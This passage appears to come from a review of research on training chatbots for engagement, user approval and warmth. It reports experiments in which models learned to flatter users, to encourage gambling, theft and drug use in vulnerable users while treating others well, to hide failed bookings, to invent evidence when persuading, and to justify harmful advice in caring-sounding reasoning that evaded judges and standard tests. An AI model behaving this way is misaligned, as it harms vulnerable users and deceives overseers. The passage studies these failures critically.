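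People apparently give lower ratings when they notice harm, but higher ratings for some harm they miss. However, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Studies of well-being also give mixed results. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's immediate mood more than writing a journal did, particularly when the subject was negative. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked heavier use of companion chatbots to lower well-being later, through continued heavy use. This indirect association was very small, and the direct one was not significant. The two findings are compatible, since a conversation can briefly improve someone's mood even if months of heavy use don't improve their well-being. Together with the ratings, these findings support the premise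 for some users and some replies, but not for engagement in general.

### What training does with an imperfect score

The simplest way to optimize a chatbot is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model drafts N replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried this on Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained reward models on signals such as whether the user kept talking, and had the app choose the highest-scoring of four drafts. Conversations became up to 70% longer. Choosing from sixteen drafts lengthened them by about another 14%.

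The effect also depended on what the reward model predicted. In a thirty-day test, a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 24% longer and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Evidently, retention depends on more than how long users keep talking. The tests measured engagement but not harm, so they support only the first half of the second premise, that training can find more engaging replies. They don't show whether those replies are worse for the user.

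Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality that a score is supposed to represent. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized a chatbot against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed the formula

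true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the original model's usual ones. The constant α sets the initial improvement and β sets how quickly errors build up. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it then held in a test with up to 60,000.

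Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the smaller reward model's training data, such as extremely long ones. Random error in that model's scores can't explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring replies would still be better on average, just by less than their scores implied.

More data reduces this problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases it by only about 40%. Developers also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty works if very large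 errors in the reward are extremely rare. If they are more common, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. In the reward models they examined, such errors appeared to be rare enough for the penalty to work.

All this theory concerns a score that stops tracking what it was trained to predict. Even a perfect predictor of engagement would favour a flattering reply if flattery were engaging, so better data would make the chatbot more effective at increasing engagement even when that goes against the user's interests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the mismatch between people's recorded choices and what they really want. Their curve is therefore a poor forecast of harm to users, which could begin with the first step of training instead of after a peak.

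For that kind of harm, the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is more useful. It shows that training a model lightly to raise a score makes a behaviour more common if the original model's replies with that behaviour score higher on average than its other replies. To test this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of N replies, sycophancy increased with N on those questions and decreased on the others. The same training can therefore make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on which replies score higher.

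### An example with four replies

An invented example shows how this selection could affect different users. Every possible reply has a score for appeal and a score for harm, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the correlation between them is r. A reply that is 1 SD more appealing than average is then r SD more harmful on average. The most appealing of four random replies is, on average, about 1.03 SD above the mean in appeal, so choosing it raises average harm by about 1.03r SD.

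Now suppose that the company subtracts a penalty and chooses the reply with the highest value of appeal − k × harm. The covariance of this new score with harm is r − k, and its standard deviation is √(1 − 2rk + k²). The change in average harm becomes

1.03(r − k) / √(1 − 2rk + k²)

which is zero when k equals r. A company that measures a correlation of 0.2 among its users as a whole would therefore set k at 0.2. But a vulnerable user may be drawn to precisely the replies that do most damage. The table shows what happens if r is 0.2 for typical users and 0.8 for vulnerable ones.

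| Penalty weight k | Change in harm, typical users | Change in harm, vulnerable users | Gain in appeal, typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.21 SD | +0.82 SD | 1.03 SD |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.73 SD | 1.01 SD |
| 0.8 | −0.54 SD | 0 | 0.75 SD |

The penalty of 0.2 fully protects typical users and barely reduces appeal, but it removes only about an eighth of the extra harm to vulnerable users. For them, replies as bad as the worst 1% before selection become more than three times as common. A penalty of 0.8 would protect them too, but the company would give up about a quarter of the gain in appeal for everyone else. If one user in 300 were vulnerable, the smaller penalty would leave average harm across all users only 0.002 SD higher, which no ordinary test would detect.

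The correlations are made up, and nobody has shown that real ones differ this much between groups. The normal distributions are easier to defend, because Aouad and colleagues found that optimizing against real reward models closely resembles choosing among normally distributed options with noisy information. But the example probably understates what reinforcement learning can do. Best-of-N sampling chooses among replies the model already gives, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from a model that earlier steps have changed, so the shifts can add up.

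### Whether anything cancels the pull

A company could give each kind of prompt its own penalty. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common, and this minimum varies from prompt to prompt. A single penalty for all prompts needs fewer resources and is more practical, but it guarantees only that the average rate of agreement doesn't rise, which is the weakness in the four-reply example. Both versions need a detector for sycophantic agreement. Because no detector is perfect, training may teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as presenting only the facts that suit the user.

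*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an existing method that adjusts the weight of a penalty automatically during training, so nobody has to guess it. The method sets a limit, then raises the weight on a constraint while the model is violating it and lowers the weight once the model complies. The method works only for harms that someone has decided to measure.

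General training in good behaviour may do little by itself to stop a chatbot from taking over a user's judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into doing this. Using the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies neither reduced nor substantially raised the share that did so. A reward model like this wouldn't create the problem, but it would do little to counter an engagement signal that favoured such replies if a company added one.

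Meta's experience is the main reason to doubt that tuning chatbots for engagement always makes them more harmful. Nie and colleagues report that engagement with its AI characters grew over nine months while violations of the characters' instructions fell by 78%. They conclude that a company can improve engagement, steerability and safety together if it monitors training carefully. But a drop in violations does not necessarily mean less flattery, since a character can follow its instructions and still flatter the user in every message.

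The third premise is the weakest as a general claim. The theory allows for a company to counteract the pull in its training, so whether a given company does has to be checked case by case.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a host who could bioengineer potato chips to maximize how many a guest eats. They were describing a platform that selects from existing content, but the analogy fits a chatbot better. A chatbot can write a glowing review of someone's business plan in seconds, while a feed can only show one that somebody has already written. This strengthens the case for expecting the problems seen in feeds to appear in chatbots, because training has many more ways to exploit a user's weakness. Generating the content also gives the company more control. Facebook can demote or remove a harmful post only after someone has written it, while a chatbot's developer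 can train the model not to write such things.

Feeds also influence the people who write for them. After Facebook's 2018 change, publishers and political parties said they felt pressure to post more divisive material. A chatbot has no outside authors competing for attention, which removes one source of harm. But repeated training can have a similar effect if each round uses the replies that did best in the previous one. Irvine and colleagues planned such a loop, using users' latest conversations to retrain the reward model and then the chatbot.

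The harm from chatbots is likely to differ from that of social media feeds. Much of the evidence about feeds concerns anger at political opponents, which attracts replies and arguments. A private chat usually involves nobody else to argue with, so agreement and praise are more plausible ways to keep someone talking. Some people hope that chatbots will draw users towards expert opinion and undo some of the damage done by social media. In a newspaper column, Brady and Finkel (2026) reject this hope because the incentives reward flattery. The results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that both views are partly right, since reward models favoured correcting the user on most factual questions but favoured agreement on a large minority.

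The inference from feeds to chatbots is stronger for companions, and for personal conversations with assistants, than for practical tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet will find out if the answer is wrong, and may not come back. Return visits then partly measure usefulness, and engagement conflicts less with the user's interests. But someone who asks a companion character whether their friends secretly despise them can't quickly check the answer.

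Another difference is that chatbot developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which gives some protection that a feed lacks. This difference is smaller than it may seem. Facebook also penalized posts it judged harmful, but very high engagement scores could overwhelm the penalty. OpenAI's account of its own testing also showed that a company can test for malicious users much more thoroughly than for flattery.

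Harm is harder to find in chats than in feeds because usually only the user and the company can see a chat. Strangers can contradict a false post, and researchers can copy a feed and audit it. The chatbot also adapts to the person during the conversation, without retraining. In 2025 Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted that chatbots would become more engaging than feeds, partly because they are personalized. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI exploits social cues, such as by mirroring the user, to get better ratings.

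A chatbot that adapts to its users can behave well with most people and badly with a few. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a tester who chats as an ordinary user might never see how the chatbot treats vulnerable people. But a model that can recognise distress well enough to exploit it can also use that ability to respond with more care. Adaptation strengthens the case that harm could be concentrated and hidden, but it does not show that harm must occur.

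### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a developer can tell before training starts which harms to expect. Flattery should become more common on the kinds of prompt where the untrained model's flattering drafts score higher on the engagement signal. A developer can identify these by scoring a few dozen drafts per prompt. If flattery increases just as much where such drafts score lower, the argument is missing something important.

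Tuning for engagement should change refusal much less than it changes care for the user. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect shrinks towards zero when the original model almost never behaves in the harmful way, because selection has almost nothing to amplify. This applies to a model that reliably refuses to help build a bomb. If its refusals weaken anyway, the likely cause is a side effect of retraining, not the appeal of harmful replies.

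Harm should increase with training pressure, but not in proportion to it. In the four-reply example without a penalty, choosing from sixteen replies instead of four raises the extra harm by only about 70%. The direction of the effect can even change as pressure increases, because a few harmful replies with extremely high scores may hardly matter under light training but dominate under heavy training. A mild trial run could therefore give false reassurance.

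Who rates the replies should also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. Hearts and thumbs-up from users always come from the person who wrote the prompt, so a reward model trained on them should favour agreement more than one trained on independent raters' judgments.

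Finally, the worst effects should fall on vulnerable users and barely show in averages. In simulations by Marcus Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of all users.

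## Experiments that train models on simulated approval

To study what training on approval does to a chatbot, researchers have a second language model play the user. Training a chatbot on the reactions of vulnerable people and recording what it told them would be the surest test, but it would be expensive and hard to justify. Later researchers have built on the simulated-user experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

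### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model replied in 160 conversations, and the simulated user, usually another copy of the same model, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. The next round began with the updated model. A company that repeatedly retrained its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be using much the same process.

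The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, rather than pairs of replies. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for the conversations, which covered four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user has a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wants encouragement to carry on | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
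| Booking | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to put the user off making it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their political views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

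Before training, the model mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wants approval to sell some of the pharmacy's medication and replace it when she wins. The trained model calls the plan clever, advises her to keep a close eye on the inventory and tells her it is proud of her.

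The change was surprisingly fast, since Shapira and colleagues' theory implies that light training has little effect on behaviour the original model almost never shows. Repeated training may explain the speed. A slightly indulgent reply only has to be among the ten best-rated of 160 to become a training example, and each round builds on the last.

In the pharmacist's conversation, the model helped with a theft because the simulated user wanted it to, so it failed to refuse a harmful request as well as to care for the user. Williams and colleagues didn't test requests for help with large-scale harm to others, such as help with a bomb, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on approval weakens refusal in general.

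Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, since manipulation might be more effective with more time. The training became unstable, and the longer conversations didn't produce significantly more harm than short ones.

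### Singling out vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harm. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged in a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of vulnerable users, whom they call "gameable", and users who preferred good advice.

The two groups differed in the instructions given to the rating model and in the notes the chatbot saw on each user. For example, the instructions for a vulnerable user told the rating model that this person wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". The chatbot couldn't see those instructions. Its notes, which were like the memory that some chatbots keep between sessions, described vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

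Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most approval, because the same encouragement would have displeased the other 98%. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group got smaller.

They also gave one model, trained with 10% vulnerable users, the same conversation with two sets of notes about the user. In the conversation, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work asked about the small amount left in his car. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him that a small hit was what he needed to keep his job. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation and offered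 to help him plan the week.

Deleting words like "gullible" from a chatbot's memory wouldn't prevent this targeting. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that people who liked red rewarded harm and people who liked blue didn't, and it learned this faster than it had with the original notes. In another follow-up, the conversations opened identically, and the model had to work out from the user's next message which kind of user it was talking to. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. With poorer information, the model targeted users less accurately, and more people who had never rewarded harm received harmful replies.

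### Safeguards that partly worked or backfired

A company could try to keep the benefits of user feedback by adding ordinary safety training. Williams and colleagues tested this by adding two public datasets of replies that people had compared for harmlessness. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that general examples of good conduct teach a model little about how to treat a user whose notes describe them as dependent, while user feedback kept rewarding the model for exploiting those users.

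The second safeguard used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it considered harmful before training. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

They failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned to give such replies by training on the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the judge failed to detect the harm, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by suggesting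 other dates or destinations. This is harder for users to notice than a false confirmation, which they would discover at the airport, because someone who decides not to travel may never suspect anything.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that come with a hint, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In another, the model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and the test measures whether it gives more praise when the user claims to have written the work. The toxicity test measures whether the model, given the beginning of a sentence, continues it with something offensive.

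Many test scores hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data improved the models' scores but left the therapy conversations about as harmful as before, so a company that relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that its safeguard had worked.

Models often carried the harmful behaviour over to topics beyond those used in training, and sometimes to new settings. One model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests missed the behaviour because their quiz questions give no sign of a dependent user who wants permission. A judge model that read replies to conversations like those used in training recognised the open encouragement in therapy talk but struggled with subtler steering.

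The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone checking the reasoning for malice would mostly have found expressions of concern. In a deliberately absurd test, only one of twenty replies advised against taking methamphetamine, even though the notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user.

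### Whether larger models are safer

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were vulnerable. A separate judge model scored each reply for harmfulness, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the replies to vulnerable users were than those to everyone else.

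Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk, where the correlation between model size and this gap was −0.84, but more in action advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

To explain the difference, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. In the original version, the model had no role and could recognise vulnerable users only by how much their writing sought approval. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy talk. Larger models seem to be better both at acting on an explicit warning to be careful and at noticing and exploiting a hint.

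Safety training gave some protection. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The training method may also have limited exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforced replies the model already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead used KTO with the best-rated conversations from a large batch, which gave a rare harmful reply a better chance of becoming a training example.

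These results were hard to predict from the untrained models. Three models in the Qwen family treated both groups equally at first, yet the smallest of the three ended up more exploitative than two even smaller models. Scores on existing tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing, correlated only weakly with exploitation after training on approval (between −0.09 and +0.21). A sycophancy test predicted exploitation well in action advice, less clearly in politics and not at all in therapy talk.

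These models are small by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. If it does, a more capable chatbot will be safer when its instructions include a reminder to be careful and riskier when they don't.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, the model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. It was told to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated readers then each chose the post they would "like". GPT-4o-mini played the readers from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

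El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that post. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each reader thought of the two posts.

In the best-known result, El and Zou report that training Qwen with text feedback increased engagement by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The engagement figure is in percentage points above an even split, because simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The other two are relative increases from very low rates.

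| Share of social media posts | Model | Before training | After text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Containing disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe or illegal acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Encouraging unsafe or illegal acts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Across the 1,024 test articles, Qwen wrote about 17 posts with disinformation before training and about 49 after. Posts encouraging unsafe acts rose from about 16 to 19, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o checked the posts three times, and the share it flagged for the untrained model alone ranged from 1.4% to 2.0%.

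A post also counted as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o found a number in it that wasn't in the article, such as 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. This test catches small exaggerations but would miss an invented quotation. By the same measure, Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so approval and accuracy don't always conflict.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of disinformation still rose, from 2.70% to 4.79% (a 77% increase), but with rejection fine-tuning it fell by 12%. Encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly on average. Qwen's rate of disinformation before any training had been 1.66% in the original experiments, and presumably differed here because Qwen had written a new set of posts. A change of one percentage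 point may therefore mean little, though the rise with text feedback was larger than that.

In the other tasks, populist language in campaign speeches and misleading claims in sales pitches increased more consistently, with both models, both training methods and both audiences. With the first audience, for example, rejection fine-tuning raised the share of Qwen's speeches with populist language from 27% to 30%. These results support the modest claim that people can predict a kind of harm that will become more common, but the famous 188.6% figure is weak evidence for it.

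### Whether simulated users decide the result in advance

The obvious weakness of these experiments is that researchers decide how the simulated users behave. In the therapy-talk setting, researchers specified in the instructions that vulnerable users wanted encouragement and that all users hated replies that refused to engage with them. A model that learned to encourage users was therefore learning what the researchers had chosen to reward. The action-advice setting was even more artificial, because simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

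Williams and colleagues accept that some of this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such harm can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. If a model can learn targeting from a small minority of users, only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones. They expect that some will, because people like to have their views confirmed and rate a reply before its consequences arrive. Users also often can't see what the chatbot did, as in the booking setting, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

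They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human raters' feedback led models to mislead those raters about whether answers were correct. Raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

The reply succeeds as an argument about what is possible, but it offers much less evidence about how large the effect would be in a real product. A simulated user rewards harm consistently, while a real person might thank the chatbot and regret it days later. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that two language models playing the same users often disagreed about how satisfied those users would be, so the result may depend on which model plays the user.

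But a model could earn high ratings from vulnerable users in harmless ways, and many of the larger models in therapy talk did. Eshuijs and colleagues analysed which features of replies earned high ratings and found that asking the user questions helped in both therapy talk and action advice.

Another way to answer the objection is to use a simulated listener that isn't instructed to reward anything bad. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims the prosecutor made up.

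With a stubborn juror, who began with a 10% chance of convicting, the untrained models invented about one claim per trial, but after 100 training steps they invented more than six. The behaviour carried over to conversations about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which weren't part of the training. Models trained on the stubborn juror used false information in nearly all trials, compared with 73% for those trained on a neutral juror.

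Persuading a juror differs from pleasing a user, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about engagement. It is still useful because it shows the harm growing during training. Honest logical argument, like lying, was associated with larger changes in the juror's mind, but the reward didn't distinguish between the two.

Wei and colleagues had more success with safeguards than Williams and colleagues did. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The researchers could check claims against a list of evidence, which a company doesn't have for most private conversations.

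Simulated listeners may also be unusually easy to fool. El and Zou point out that real people have outside knowledge and might punish invented facts. Their one test with humans only partly supports the simulation. People preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which was close to the result with simulated customers. But the test involved just 38 people and measured whether the descriptions were more persuasive, not whether they misled anyone.

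Records of real conversations help show whether people reward the kinds of reply these models learned to give. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Distorted beliefs usually came from flattering confirmation of what users already thought, and most often users were actively seeking that confirmation.

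*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversation length. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, claimed to be sentient or told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but it can't show that these messages kept people talking, because people who were already absorbed may have prompted such replies from the chatbot. A reward model that predicts continued chat would learn the association in either case.

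Vulnerable users may also be rarer in practice than in the targeting experiment, where they made up 2% of users. Severe vulnerability was about one-sixth as common in Sharma and colleagues' data, and many vulnerable users may not reward harm. However, a popular chatbot can learn from millions of conversations, while the simulations used batches of 160. Only training on real reactions, such as Meta's, could show whether models would still target vulnerable users when those users are rarer and their ratings less consistent.

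## Experiments that train models to sound warm

In the experiments with simulated users, researchers rewarded models for winning approval. A company can also make a chatbot friendly by training it to imitate friendly replies, without any signal from users. If that alone makes a chatbot less honest, keeping engagement data out of training won't be enough to protect users.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound more caring and informal, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without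 using ratings or a reward model.

The researchers used an automatic measure to confirm that the models had become warmer. It uses a small language model to compare how probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

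### Where the warm models went wrong

The models answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The originals gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The increases reported in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, are well above this average.

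In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss it as if it might help.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much the answer mattered. In some versions the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

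| What the researchers added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 extra points when the user stated a false belief. The increase when users expressed sadness is more worrying for vulnerable users, because the user has only mentioned feeling low and hasn't suggested any answer.

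### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they had not simply become less capable. The one exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

Shorter replies don't explain the increase in errors either. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, and error rates were about 0.3 points lower for each additional 100 characters, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found an increase of 7.0 points.

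In the most informative control, the researchers trained models on the same conversations but with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning or rewriting had caused the additional errors, the cold models should have got worse too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this control for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, and the published version added GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is less well controlled because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, which makes each training step smaller.

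The last control used a system prompt to make the models warm instead of training them to be. Errors increased again, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. They were largest when the user stated a false belief, reaching 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also found that the effect of a warm prompt depends heavily on the model. They gave GPT-4o-mini four prompts of increasing warmth, and its accuracy in mathematics fell at each step, from 91.5% to 86.1%. This is some evidence that warmer prompts reduce accuracy more, but Llama-3.1-8B showed no such trend. The prompt from the Oxford study raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. The same prompt lowered Llama's score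 in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%.

### Refusal held while care for the user declined

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The warm and original models refused at similar rates. The researchers had kept refusals in the training conversations to avoid teaching the models to comply with everything.

As the theory predicts, the two kinds of harm avoidance diverged. The warm models still declined harmful requests, but they told users more falsehoods, especially users who were sad or already mistaken. The researchers also report early evidence that warm models were more likely to side wrongly with users who asked for personal advice. A company that tested only refusal, general knowledge and mathematics would have seen little reason to withhold most of these models.

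Models trained to sound warm may not always refuse harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rebuilt the warm training data and trained four small models on it. They measured how often each model failed to refuse, first on direct harmful requests and then on a mix of plain requests and requests disguised in various ways.

| Model | Direct requests not refused, original → warm | Plain and disguised requests not refused, original → warm |
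|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38% → 52% | 67% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% → 56% | 88% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% → 49% | 78% → 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% → 36% | 78% → 78% |

These results don't support, as a general rule, the abstract's claim that warmth training weakens a model's resistance to such requests. Refusal weakened in two models on the first test and in one on the second. In the other cases it held steady or improved, sometimes by a lot. Llama refused almost nothing before the training, so its refusal rate could hardly fall.

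The test is also crude. A program searched each reply for about 30 typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", so it would miss a refusal in unusual words and would count a reply that apologised and then complied as a refusal. Cheung and Yang also used a learning rate twenty times the one used for the Oxford study's open models, which may have disrupted their models more. It is safer to conclude that warmth training affects refusal unpredictably in small models, whereas its effect on accuracy in the Oxford study went in the same direction in all five models.

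### Whether warmth is the cause

One rival explanation is that the warm training data had lost some of its accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts when it rewrote replies, but they compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals. If 3% of the rewrites had lost something important, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in five. The cold control shows that rewriting in general did no harm, but a warm rewrite might be more likely to soften a correction or drop a caveat. In that case the models would have learned to do the same directly from their training examples. This would change the explanation more than the practical lesson, since a company that made its training data the same way would have the same problem.

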